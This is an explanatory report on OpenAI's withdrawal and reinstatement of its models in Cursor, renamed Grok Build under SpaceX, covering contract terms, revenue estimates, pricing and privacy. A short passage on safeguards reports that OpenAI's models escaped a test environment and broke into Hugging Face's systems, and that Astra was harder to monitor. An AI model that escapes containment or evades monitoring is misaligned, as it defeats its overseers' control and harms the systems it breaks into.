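OpenAI never treated 12 November as final. On a help page from early September, it told Cursor's users that it was "planning" to wind down the contract and would share the official termination date once both companies had confirmed it. Until then, Cursor would keep the OpenAI models "it uses today", though Cursor could end access sooner. This fits what Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said in August about talks with OpenAI's team.

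OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the statement on Cursor, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for developers. GPT-6 Sol and the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. By 2 December there was also a 6.2 version of Sol, which is listed in Grok Build's announcement. Some coverage of the December agreement still calls Astra unreleased, which stopped being true in September.

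OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Reuters describes the extension as temporary but gives no new date or reason. Pearl, relying on OpenAI's blog post, writes that the company "appears to have kept delaying", so OpenAI may have extended the deadline more than once. This means SpaceX renamed the tool while its supply of OpenAI models was still provisional.

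The extension probably needed SpaceX's consent. OpenAI had said in August that it was giving the maximum notice its contract provided, so it could not have lengthened the notice alone. The two companies may have signed a short amendment, or OpenAI may have suspended its notice while they talked. OpenAI had good reason to get something in writing, because a company that lets its own cancellation date pass and carries on as before can weaken its right to cancel later.

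### Did Cursor have any GPT-6 model before December?

Cursor's subscribers almost certainly had no GPT-6 model in their plans. Cursor announced on its forum in July that it was adding the GPT-5.6 family, but OpenAI said on 28 August that it would provide no future models, and every GPT-6 model came out after that. Microsoft's competing coding tool, GitHub Copilot, had Astra by 4 September, the day after the model's release, according to GitHub (2026).

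OpenAI's wording in its 2 December post on X, which Constantin reproduces, suggests the same thing. OpenAI wrote that the agreement "brings OpenAI models, including Astra," to Grok Build. OpenAI may have already relaxed its rule during the November extension, but neither Reuters nor Constantin mentions this.

The rule applied only to models that Cursor supplied. Developers who used their own OpenAI key could choose from the models available to their OpenAI account, which from September could in principle include Astra. However, an agent must call tools to open files and run tests, and Astra can call tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses API. Astra could therefore have worked as an agent this way only if Cursor's software used that API. OpenAI also suggested installing an extension that ran Codex inside Cursor and did not depend on Cursor's menu.

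The word "keeps" in OpenAI's update to its August statement is therefore accurate for GPT-5.6 and the older models, but not for GPT-6. The agreement ended a three-month wait for GPT-6, during which people who paid Cursor for a choice of models could not choose OpenAI's best one.

### Two posts, minutes apart

Grok Build's account on X announced the agreement first, and OpenAI followed within minutes. Grok Build said it would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2, and that it was "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models". OpenAI thanked the teams at both companies and wrote about technical progress.

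OpenAI also said that the agreement contained stronger protections. These do not appear in the Grok Build remarks that Reuters and Constantin report, so for now OpenAI is the only source for them. The omission is not especially suspicious, because SpaceX had little to gain from advertising limits on its use of data from its own product, and OpenAI would be taking a risk if it invented terms that SpaceX could publicly deny.

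"The whole GPT-6 family" probably means the general-purpose models. The family also includes GPT-6 Rosalind, for biological research, and GPT-6 Cyber, for investigating security flaws. OpenAI restricts Rosalind to approved organizations and requires developers to go through Daybreak, its program for approved security teams, to use Cyber. It seems very unlikely to put either one in a menu that millions of developers can open.

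OpenAI asked for more protection from SpaceX than it had before, so the arrangement is probably less friendly than Pearl's summary in Gizmodo suggests. Pearl wrote that the companies' chief executives don't get along but their products can, which is a fair description of the announcements, in which OpenAI credited "the teams" and named neither Musk nor Altman. Pearl also wrote that OpenAI's original reason was that Cursor had broken its contract, but OpenAI had made that complaint about Twitter and xAI, and had praised Cursor. The new protections are therefore better understood as a restraint on Cursor's owner than as a remedy for anything Cursor did.

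### What each part commits the companies to

Under the basic commitment, OpenAI will supply models and SpaceX will offer them. Neither company has publicly promised that OpenAI's next generation will be included, or that it will reach Grok Build on the day of release. This matters because OpenAI also sells Codex, and could honor an agreement to supply models while still giving each new one to its own customers, or to GitHub's, some weeks earlier. SpaceX has similar freedom. The phrase "a variety of third-party models" doesn't mention OpenAI, and SpaceX could offer a competitor's model while making its own cheaper or easier to find.

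OpenAI also said it "will expand access to Astra models to more developers and businesses". Together with the post on X, this means some of Grok Build's customers will get Astra, but neither statement specifies how many, on which plans or by when. GitHub, by comparison, named specific Copilot plans that would get Astra, including Pro+ and Max. There is also no indication that Grok Build's users will get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, which OpenAI had limited to a handful of partners in September.

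The agreement's protections address OpenAI's August complaint most directly, but they are also its vaguest part. According to Reuters, they govern how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used. Rules about the models would restrict what people may ask them to do, for example by banning requests to attack a hospital's network, while rules about outputs would restrict how the answers are used, including whether SpaceX may train Grok on them. The agreement very likely forbids such training, because even OpenAI's standard terms do.

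"Stronger" presumably means stronger than in the old contract with Cursor, but that contract is secret too. At least three kinds of data could fall on either side of the line:

- **Developers' reactions.** A rule about "outputs" may or may not cover the record of which edits developers kept.
- **Old answers.** If Cursor stored answers from earlier years, a new rule might not reach them, because it might apply only to answers produced after 2 December.
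- **Own-key requests.** OpenAI answers these under its contract with the individual developer, not its contract with SpaceX.

The companies also haven't said who will check whether SpaceX complies. The agreement may provide for an audit, or SpaceX may only have to certify once a year that it has complied. Certification would be much weaker. OpenAI could still withdraw its models if it discovered a breach, but it would have little chance of discovering one.

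OpenAI promised to work on its safeguards. Reuters describes this as "improvements" and Constantin as "continued investment", which commits OpenAI to very little because it would surely have invested anyway. Some safeguards were already in place. When OpenAI released Astra to developers in September, it included a monitor that checks the model's work as an agent for signs of misbehavior and can stop a conversation for review. Since June, OpenAI has also offered a dashboard of blocked requests, sorted by an identifier that business customers can attach for each user. With these identifiers, the operator of a tool like Grok Build can trace a dangerous request to one account without shutting out everyone else.

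This work was needed. When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in some evaluations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In July, the company had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But these safeguards deal with a model that misbehaves or a user who misuses it, and would not reveal whether SpaceX engineers had copied stored answers into Grok's training data.

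OpenAI said in the announcement that the two companies had together made "important technical progress that will allow us to keep our models available", but it did not say what that progress was. If the statement is literally true, engineers had to build something before the companies could settle the matter.

One possibility is a system that keeps the outputs of OpenAI's models away from the people who train Grok. Another is a way of passing user identifiers to OpenAI, so that it can see who is behind a suspicious request. Either would let OpenAI rely less on SpaceX's good intentions, which it had doubted in August. The phrase could also refer to something more ordinary, such as adapting the tool's harness to Astra. That would be useful to developers, but it would be odd to describe it as what allowed OpenAI to stay. The phrase therefore more likely refers to a technical control, though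 companies also use phrases like this to make a commercial compromise sound better.

### Money, duration and a way out

Neither company disclosed the financial terms or, according to Pearl, said whether any money changed hands to make the deal possible. SpaceX presumably pays OpenAI for what its subscribers use, as Cursor did before the sale. It may now pay a higher rate or have guaranteed OpenAI a minimum amount of business. GitHub bills its customers for Astra at OpenAI's list price, but that doesn't reveal what GitHub or SpaceX pays OpenAI.

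The companies gave no end date either. An agreement that "keeps" models available could run for several years or come up for renewal next summer.

The terms for ending the new agreement may matter more than its length. The old contract let OpenAI leave because Cursor had a new owner, a reason it can't use again unless SpaceX sells the business. If OpenAI can leave the new agreement only after a breach, it will have to prove misuse, which it seemed anxious to avoid in August. If it can leave for any reason at short notice, it is much better protected, but Grok Build's customers could face another cutoff whenever the two companies fall out. A contract might also let OpenAI suspend service quickly on reasonable suspicion and restore it after an investigation, which would give both sides some protection.

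SpaceX may never have to publish the terms of the agreement. US securities rules generally require a listed company to file ordinary supply contracts only when its business substantially depends on them. Truell said in August that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, and Cursor was only one part of SpaceX, which also launches rockets and runs a satellite network.

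## Why did OpenAI change its mind?

OpenAI attributes its reversal to stronger protections for its models and to technical progress the two companies made together. That is probably part of the reason, since it addresses the concern OpenAI raised in August. But OpenAI also had a lot of revenue at stake, and SpaceX had a $60 billion purchase to protect. Neither company has said that money influenced the December agreement, so the commercial explanations are inferred from what each had to gain or lose.

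Most of the commercial reasons for a deal already existed on 28 August, when OpenAI decided to leave anyway. They can explain why OpenAI might have wanted a deal, but not why it wanted one in December and not in August.

### The protections

Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core products, said the August decision "boils down to trust", according to the software vendor Beam AI. If OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to keep its models' answers out of Grok's training data, a system that kept them out without requiring trust would remove the objection.

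The timing fits, since the companies would have needed weeks to negotiate such a system and probably longer to build it. OpenAI may have extended the November deadline because the work wasn't finished. By contrast, OpenAI had no obvious reason to think better of Musk. He still ran SpaceX, and he had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI and said he would appeal, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cancels Cursor Partnership Citing Distrust of Elon Musk*.

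However, OpenAI would probably have given the same explanation if it had come back mainly for the money. It had told developers that it couldn't trust SpaceX, so it would have been hard to admit that it wanted the revenue back. The terms would be better evidence of its motive. If SpaceX accepted an outside audit, or a barrier between OpenAI's outputs and the people who train Grok, OpenAI got something it lacked in August. If SpaceX only repeated the promises in OpenAI's standard contract, the protections look more like an excuse to return.

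### What was Cursor worth to OpenAI?

In August, Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic. Beam AI took this figure as the size of the damage to Cursor, and said Cursor's range of suppliers had limited it.

If spending followed traffic, OpenAI had little revenue to lose. Beam AI puts Cursor's annualized revenue, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, at roughly $2.6 billion. The Information reported $2.7 billion when SpaceX still had only an option to buy the company. If, purely as an illustration, Cursor paid 60 percent of its $2.6 billion to model makers and OpenAI received 5 percent of those payments, the model makers would get $1.56 billion a year in total, including $78 million for OpenAI.

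The 60 percent is only an assumption, and Cursor's accounts might not show whether it is right. The Information cites Cursor as an example of a startup that books part of the cost of running models as marketing. This raises its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, but doesn't reduce what it pays its suppliers.

The 5 percent figure is a bigger problem because it is a share of traffic, and the share of spending could differ. Truell did not say whether he was counting requests, tokens or something else. If he counted requests, completing one line of code counts as much as an agent's request to rework a whole project, which may cost hundreds of times more. Prices per token also differ between models.

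Cursor's traffic presumably also includes work done by its own models, for which it pays no other model maker. If those models handled 80 percent of the traffic, OpenAI's 5 percent would be a quarter of the remaining 20 percent handled by outside suppliers. The table shows how much the estimate depends on these assumptions. Every row uses $2.6 billion of revenue, with 60 percent going to outside model makers.

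| Assumption | OpenAI's share of payments | OpenAI's revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Payments match Truell's traffic figure | 5% | $78 million |
| Cursor's own models handle 80% of traffic, and outside models all cost the same | 25% | $390 million |
| As above, but OpenAI's models cost twice as much as other outside models | 40% | $624 million |
| OpenAI earns $1 billion | 64% | $1 billion |

Sottiaux also objected to Truell's figure. He replied that token counts do not measure revenue or the value created, and asked Truell to publish his calculation, according to 凤凰网's *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026). Both men had an interest in the figure. Truell was reassuring customers who were about to lose OpenAI's models, and Sottiaux did not want those models dismissed as ones Cursor's users rarely used.

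A share of traffic is also a poor guide to how many customers would leave. If 100 developers each made 100 requests a month, OpenAI's models would handle 5 percent of the total whether five developers used nothing else or 50 developers each sent them ten requests, perhaps their hardest. A cutoff would give the five a strong reason to leave, but many of the 50 might stay and send those ten requests to Claude.

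### The billion-dollar estimate

A week after the August announcement, Maxwell Zeff reported a much larger figure in WIRED. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026), he wrote that Cursor had been among OpenAI's five biggest customers at the start of 2026, and that by spring OpenAI valued the partnership at more than $1 billion in annualized revenue. 凤凰网 attributes the figures to people familiar with the matter and says OpenAI declined to comment. Several other sites repeated the number, but all of these accounts trace back to WIRED, so they count as one piece of evidence.

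According to 凤凰网, the billion-dollar figure from WIRED's sources was an estimate of what Cursor would bring in for OpenAI, based on how the partnership was going at the time. Cursor had not promised to pay that amount, though some headlines made it sound as if OpenAI had given up a billion-dollar contract. OpenAI may never have received that much in any twelve months.

The estimate is about thirteen times the $78 million in the illustration, but it doesn't show that Truell's figure was false. OpenAI made the estimate in the spring, and Truell spoke at the end of August. In between, Cursor released Grok 4.5 and 4.6 with SpaceXAI, and subscribers may have moved much of their work to those models.

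The estimate also implies that Cursor was on course to pay OpenAI more than a third of its revenue, and Anthropic was another large supplier. Shopifreaks (2026), citing VentureBeat, reports in a separate item that Cursor and GitHub Copilot together brought Anthropic about $1.2 billion of the $5 billion it reached last year. Cursor may therefore have been spending well over 60 percent of its revenue on models in the spring. By August, OpenAI's annual sales to Cursor were probably far more than $78 million, but may have been well below $1 billion.

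### Revenue and the planned listing

In early September, OpenAI was preparing to go public in 2027, according to 凤凰网. Its annualized revenue had reportedly passed $40 billion, so even $1 billion from Cursor would have been less than 2.5 percent of it. OpenAI could afford to lose that, but the loss would still have been awkward to explain to new shareholders, who usually invest for growth.

Ramp, whose lead economist Ara Kharazian tracks companies' spending on software, found that the top 1 percent of OpenAI's customers accounted for 80 percent of its revenue from businesses, Shopifreaks reports. More than 9,000 organizations had each used over 10 billion tokens through OpenAI's API, and nearly 200 had passed a trillion, but replacing one of its five largest customers would still take time.

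OpenAI would have lost less than Cursor's whole bill, though, because some developers would have followed its models elsewhere. They could have opened their own OpenAI accounts or switched to Codex. By returning, OpenAI gave up the advantage that IDC (2026) had expected Codex to gain from the cutoff. Leaving would also have saved OpenAI the cost of running the models for Cursor and freed computing capacity that it could have sold to someone else.

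The same analysis also gives OpenAI a reason to return. IDC expected the withdrawal to give SpaceX more incentive to combine Cursor's software with Grok and compete directly with the leading coding models, so OpenAI would have lost a customer and helped a competitor. AInauten's *OpenAI Cut Off a Billion-Dollar Customer to Avoid Elon Musk* also described an opening for Anthropic and Google to take over the work OpenAI's models had been doing in Cursor.

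OpenAI must have known most of this when it gave notice. It had made the billion-dollar estimate months before, and preparations for the listing had probably begun before the week a newspaper reported it. Revenue could explain the reversal only if something about the money changed after OpenAI gave notice. SpaceX may have offered a better price, or OpenAI may have found during the autumn that few of Cursor's subscribers were moving to Codex to get GPT-6. Neither company has published figures that would show whether either happened.

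A stock market listing also gives OpenAI a reason to be wary of SpaceX. Ifeng (凤凰网) noted that OpenAI wanted to show investors a stable business, ideally one that didn't depend too much on Musk's goodwill. Under the December agreement, some of OpenAI's revenue depends on a company Musk controls.

### SpaceX's $60 billion purchase

SpaceX had good reason to make concessions. It paid about 23 times Cursor's annualized revenue, a price that only makes sense if the business keeps growing. At that ratio, losing customers who bring in 5 percent of revenue, or $130 million a year, would cut Cursor's value by about $3 billion. SpaceX's own models were also not an obvious substitute for OpenAI's. Kay summed up Musk's address as "Grok Is Falling Behind" in the headline of *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

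SpaceX was also about to put Grok's name on a tool that many people had chosen for its range of models. If SpaceX was already planning the new name in the autumn, losing OpenAI's models around the same time would have strengthened the suspicion that it meant to push everyone toward Grok. This is one of the few commercial pressures that may have grown between August and December.

SpaceX could certainly survive losing OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) put SpaceX's market value at $2.64 trillion in June, which made Cursor's price a little over 2 percent of the total. But Musk's public indifference and Truell's 5 percent figure are weak evidence that the models were dispensable. Both men had a reason to sound unconcerned in public while Cursor was talking to OpenAI, since a customer who admits to needing a supplier usually gets a worse price.

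A more serious objection is that SpaceX might have saved money by letting OpenAI leave, since it pays no outside supplier for requests that Grok handles. If SpaceX was paying OpenAI several hundred million dollars a year, and most subscribers who used OpenAI's models would have accepted Grok or Claude instead, the cutoff could have improved Cursor's finances. SpaceX signed anyway, which suggests that it expected the cutoff to drive away a fair number of customers, or that it wanted something else from OpenAI.

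### Computing power

SpaceX might have wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centers. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports, citing the filing for SpaceX's stock market listing, that Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That comes to $15 billion a year. The contract runs through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Moss's *Musk* (2026).

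These contracts soon brought in far more revenue for SpaceX than Cursor did. One buyer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. In the third quarter, SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, which Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes to computing leases, Cursor and Grok. If Anthropic paid the full rate all quarter, it contributed $3.75 billion, or about half. SpaceX owned Cursor for only the last 48 days of the quarter, so at $2.6 billion a year, Cursor would have added about $340 million.

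SpaceX was openly looking for more such customers. Musk said in May, "We are in discussions with other companies to do the same," according to Moss. Saleem reports in *SpaceX Locks Google Into A $920 Million-Per-Month Compute Deal After Anthropic* that SpaceX then signed a contract with Google worth $920 million a month. Both customers compete with Grok, so competition alone would not rule out OpenAI. A contract with OpenAI on Anthropic's scale would bring SpaceX fifteen times what OpenAI once hoped to earn from Cursor, and it would be foolish to lose it over a public quarrel about a coding tool.

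No direct evidence supports this explanation, however. Neither company mentioned computing power in its post about the December agreement. SpaceX disclosed the Google contract to the securities regulator and would probably have to disclose one of similar size with OpenAI, so a signed contract would be hard to keep secret for long. SpaceX may have been accommodating because it hoped for a contract with OpenAI later, but that would not explain why OpenAI returned.

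Musk's feud with Altman makes such a contract even less likely. *Anthropic's tie up with Elon Musk paves way for space data centers* (Jones, 2026) described the Anthropic contract as another way for Musk to hurt Altman, because it gave OpenAI's competitor the computing power it badly needed. Selling computing power to OpenAI would undo some of that harm. OpenAI would also have to rely on Musk for something much harder to replace than a sales channel, under a contract that might be cancellable on 90 days' notice.

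### Was the August notice a bargaining position?

OpenAI may have given notice partly to get better terms. SpaceX had little reason to accept new restrictions while the old contract was still running, and OpenAI's right to cancel was about to expire. The notice threatened SpaceX with losing OpenAI's models on a known date and left eleven weeks to negotiate. OpenAI called the date "proposed", and Truell said the two teams were already talking. His remark that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", quoted by the technology site tbreak, sounds like an appeal to reconsider.

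Other details fit a real decision to leave. In its statement, OpenAI set no conditions for staying and offered to help developers through the transition. It also said Cursor could choose an earlier end date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, so if OpenAI was bluffing, SpaceX could have exposed it at once by choosing an early date. OpenAI also attacked Musk's record in public, which was a risky way to open negotiations with him.

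OpenAI could have been ready to leave but happy to stay on better terms. A supplier in that position would give notice, keep talking and see what it was offered, which is roughly what happened. The notice was a bluff only if OpenAI would have backed down without getting any new protections from SpaceX. The November extension shows that by then OpenAI preferred more talks to an immediate cutoff, but not what it intended in August.

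Proposals that OpenAI sent to SpaceX before or soon after 28 August would be good evidence of bargaining, especially if they offered to withdraw the notice in return for specific terms. A higher price or a guaranteed minimum purchase in the new contract would also suggest bargaining, because neither prevents misuse. The bargaining explanation would be much weaker if OpenAI had refused to discuss terms in September and returned to talks only after SpaceX proposed a new technical safeguard, or if it had already assigned Cursor's computing capacity to other customers from 12 November.

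## What changes for people who use Grok Build?

Grok Build subscribers whose plans include third-party models can now use OpenAI's GPT-6 models without an OpenAI account. New customers pay OpenAI's list price for every request, on top of their subscription. This pricing comes from the plans SpaceX introduced in October, not from the December agreement. People who kept an older Cursor plan still get some use of other companies' models included in their monthly fee.

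### Which models, on which plans

On 2 December, Grok Build promised the whole GPT-6 family, but its documentation, much of it still under the Cursor name, doesn't reliably show which models have arrived. The day before, *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) found no OpenAI models in the official list, although AlternativeTo reported that they still worked. Cursor's *Available models* recommends GPT-5.6 Sol for complex tasks and mentions no GPT-6 model. The menu in the app is more reliable, and it leaves out models that their makers don't offer in the user's region.

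Since 12 October, SpaceX has sold Grok Build to new customers as part of the X Subscription, which also covers the Grok chatbot and the social network X. The Free plan and the $8 Plus plan offer only SpaceX's models. Third-party models are available on the larger plans, which are Premium at $30 a month, Super at $100 and Ultra at $200.

According to Cursor's *Pricing*, none of these fees covers OpenAI's models. Subscribers pay for those with credit bought in advance, and they can cap their spending. A more expensive plan mainly adds Grok usage. Ultra includes 12.5 times as much as Premium, but a request to Astra costs the same on both.

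Anyone who subscribed before 12 October can keep their old plan at its old price, such as Pro at $20. Old plans from Pro upwards include a monthly allowance for other companies' models. The size of the allowance is uncertain because Cursor deleted "at least $20" from its documentation in August, according to *Cursor Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to those pages. Subscribers can't undo a switch to the X Subscription, and Cornelißen notes that even customer support can't restore an old plan.

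Neither company has said that Astra needs extra approval, but it might for some businesses. When Cursor added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September, enterprise customers and those using Cursor's privacy mode needed an administrator's permission first, according to Tech Dev Notes. Enterprise administrators can also block individual models, so an employee who can't find Astra may want to ask them before changing plans.

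Because of the renaming, teams that summon the agent by typing "@Cursor" in Slack, GitHub or similar apps are supposed to type "@Build" from 7 December. SpaceX didn't say in its announcement what will happen to the old mentions, so teams need to check their templates and automated messages.

### What the planned cutoff would have removed

The cutoff would have left OpenAI's models usable in Cursor's desktop app but removed them from most of the work Cursor did elsewhere. OpenAI said in its September guide for Cursor users that a personal key worked only in local Chat and Agent, the parts of the app where a developer talks to a model or gives it a task.

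| Feature | What it does | Works with the user's own OpenAI key? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Chat and Agent | Answers questions and changes code in the desktop app | Yes, for supported models |
| Tab | Completes code as the developer types | No, it uses Cursor's built-in models |
| Auto | Chooses a model for each request | No |
| Cloud Agents and Automations | Carry out tasks on remote machines, some of them without a prompt | No |
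| Command line, API and SDK | Let developers run agents from a terminal or their own software | No |

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix the login page from the earlier example. With a personal key, she could ask an OpenAI model to do it while she sat at her computer. If she wanted a Cloud Agent to fix it overnight, she would have to use another company's model.

Tab would probably not have changed, because it didn't need OpenAI. Auto would have lost more, because Cursor recommends keeping both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 available to the router, the software behind Auto. If a company blocks one of them, the router's choices get worse, and if it blocks both, the router stops working. Without OpenAI, Cursor would have had to find a substitute or rely more on Anthropic.

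Even in the desktop app, a personal OpenAI key may have worked with fewer models than OpenAI suggested. Cursor's *Bring your own API key* limits OpenAI keys to "standard, non-reasoning chat models". A reasoning model generates extra tokens to work through a problem before it answers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as one. If Cursor applies its rule literally, a personal OpenAI key won't run Astra in Grok Build's own agent. Cursor places no such limit on keys for Microsoft's Azure, which also hosts OpenAI models, so a company with an Azure account may be able to avoid the restriction.

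OpenAI's Codex extension, which runs its own agent, avoids the problem, but it doesn't supply a model to Grok Build's Cloud Agents or any other part of the tool. For people who depend on those, the December agreement preserved access to OpenAI's models that an API key could not replace.

### What a month of use costs

OpenAI's prices have fallen since Cursor's users last got a new OpenAI model. Cursor's *GPT-5.6 Sol* listed the model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges half that for GPT-6 Sol. The original GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50, but OpenAI's *Compare models* now lists the company's most capable model, presumably a newer Astra, at $8 and $40. Its current everyday model, presumably the newest Sol, costs $2 and $10.

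An agent's bill also depends heavily on a third price, the one for cached input. Each time the agent goes round its loop, it sends the model mostly the same text. OpenAI can keep that text in a cache, a temporary store, and charge much less to read it again. The everyday model costs 10 cents per million tokens to read cached text and $2.50 per million to add new text to the cache. For the most capable model, the prices are 40 cents and $10.

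Suppose a developer gives an agent ten tasks a day for 20 working days. In each task, the agent calls the model 20 times while the conversation grows to 50,000 tokens. The model therefore reads about 500,000 tokens per task, of which 50,000 are new and 450,000 come from the cache. It also writes 10,000 tokens. The monthly total is 10 million new input tokens, 90 million cached input tokens and 2 million output tokens.

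With the everyday model, the new input costs $25, the cached input $9 and the output $20, or $54 altogether. The most capable model costs $216 for the same work. GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost $126 at the prices Cursor listed, so the agreement's main benefit for developers who don't need Astra may be a cheaper OpenAI model.

The figures in the table include the subscription but not tax. They are based on the assumptions that the old Pro plan's allowance is still worth $20 and that the developer's own key works with both models. The second assumption is doubtful.

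| Arrangement | Everyday model | Most capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Premium, using models supplied by Grok Build | $84 | $246 |
| Premium, using own key | $84 | $246 |
| Old Pro plan, using models supplied by Grok Build | $54 | $216 |
| Old Pro plan, using own key | $74 | $236 |
| Team with a Premium seat, either way | $109.50 | $271.50 |

Using a personal key saves an individual nothing here. SpaceX adds no markup to OpenAI's prices on individual plans, and Cornelißen reports that the cheap Plus plan doesn't accept personal keys. On an old plan, using a key costs more, because the developer's allowance goes unspent. It would be cheaper to put the key in the Codex extension and keep Grok Build's free plan. If Codex used the same number of tokens, the everyday model would cost $54 with no subscription.

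Teams pay more because Cursor adds a surcharge of 25 cents per million tokens on most third-party models. The surcharge applies to cached tokens and to customers who use their own API key. In this example it adds $25.50 per developer, nearly half of what OpenAI charges for the everyday model. Reading the 90 million cached tokens costs $9 at OpenAI and another $22.50 in surcharge. Cursor exempts models whose cached input costs less than 10 cents per million tokens, such as GPT-6 Luna at one cent, but the everyday model costs exactly 10 cents and is not exempt.

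Grok 4.7 would cost $77 for the same tokens at the prices in Cursor's documentation. That is more than OpenAI's everyday model would cost, because Grok's cached input is five times as expensive. But a Premium subscriber pays nothing extra for Grok until the weekly allowance runs out, so SpaceX has made its own model the cheaper choice for most new subscribers. Someone who works mostly with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models has good reason to keep an old plan.

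Actual bills could easily be half or twice these figures. A model set to reason for longer writes more tokens, and when a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the original Astra's input price and raises its output price by 50%. Running a week of normal work under a low spending cap would be sensible before choosing a plan.

### What happens to code and prompts?

The most important setting is privacy mode. When it is on, Cursor guarantees that neither it nor the model makers will train on the customer's code. Cornelißen reports that privacy mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can make it compulsory. Individual users should check the setting, especially since Cursor has already used trillions of tokens of its users' data to train Grok.

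Even in privacy mode, code leaves the developer's computer, because requests pass through SpaceX's servers to the model's maker. Cursor reduced one kind of sharing in September, when it documented a search tool that builds its index on the user's machine, so code isn't uploaded for indexing.

Using a personal key can make privacy worse. Cursor's Zero Data Retention policy, which restricts how long model makers may keep customers' data, doesn't cover requests made with a personal key, so the model maker's own policy applies. Cursor's servers also receive the key with each request, though Cursor says they don't store it. Cursor advises teams that need zero retention to use the models it supplies.

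It isn't clear whether the December agreement changes any of this. The companies described protections for OpenAI's models and outputs, not for customers' code. If a developer has privacy mode off, the agreement may stop SpaceX from training Grok on an OpenAI model's repair to the login page but still let it use the developer's description of the bug. Stronger protection for OpenAI could also reduce users' privacy if OpenAI wants an identifier for each person, or if auditors need SpaceX to keep records it would otherwise delete. Neither company has announced such a change.

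Business customers should also check which company their contract is with. The X Subscription comes from X Subscription Corp., and when SpaceX announced the new name, it did not say whether existing contracts had changed. Cornelißen advises companies to check what their data-processing agreement covers and which subcontractors handle the data, which is worth doing before anyone puts a client's code into the tool.

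### How to depend less on one supplier

Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) pointed out that a change of owner can affect which models developers can use, even if they change nothing in their own software. The December agreement doesn't remove that risk, but teams can reduce the damage with fairly little effort.

The cheapest step is to keep instructions for the agent with the code, which requires no purchase. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) recommends storing prompts, tests and project rules (in a file called AGENTS.md) because they are much easier to move than an agent's saved memory or automations built on one platform. For instance, a test that submits an empty password will check the login page whichever model repaired it. Collecting rules that are scattered across settings or were never written down might take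 a day or two on a medium-sized project, and someone has to keep them current.

Connections to other software take more work. Many agents reach databases and issue trackers through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but Popular AI notes that each tool still needs its own configuration. Grok Build's terminal tool can import settings from Anthropic's Claude Code, including permissions and MCP connections. This can also bring in passwords and overly broad permissions, so someone should spend an hour or so reviewing the result.

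A team should also try a second model on its own work, because public test scores may not reflect how well a model handles its code. It could take 20 bugs it has already fixed, restore the code to how it was before each fix, and give each bug to both models. At the rates in the monthly example, 20 tasks cost about $5.40 with OpenAI's everyday model and $21.60 with its most capable one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model that the code editor Zed lists at $3 for input and $15 for output, would cost about $9.50 before Zed's markup. Reviewing 40 answers at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours, so the developer's time would cost far more than the models.

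The last step is to set up another way to reach the preferred model. An OpenAI account with a spending limit and the Codex extension would let developers keep working at their desk if Grok Build lost OpenAI's models. Zed charges 10 percent more than OpenAI, which would add $5.40 to the $54 monthly bill. GitHub's Copilot also offers Astra. Running one real task a month through the backup would cost about 27 cents with the everyday model and would reveal an expired key before the backup was needed.

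Cloud Agents and Automations are harder to replace because they don't work with personal keys. A team that relies on them for something urgent, such as checking every change before release, should write a script that runs the essential tests without an AI model. The script might take a few days to write, and it will also be useful when Grok Build is down.

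## Have model makers cut off rivals before, and does the law limit it?

Anthropic has cut off rivals several times since June 2025, usually with far less warning than OpenAI gave Cursor. The law rarely prevents this. Competition law in the US and the EU generally requires a company to supply a rival only if the company dominates its market, and OpenAI almost certainly doesn't.

### Windsurf, June 2025

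The closest precedent is Windsurf, a coding tool that, like Cursor, offered models from many makers. In spring 2025 OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and by early May the press was reporting a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would cut off direct access to several Claude models within five days, according to *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026).

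Windsurf said in a post, now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), that it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity". It found some Claude capacity at other hosting companies, but not enough, so users on its free plan could use the affected models only with their own key. It also cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4, then Anthropic's newer model, was available in Windsurf only to users with their own key.

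Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude because selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd", and he also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

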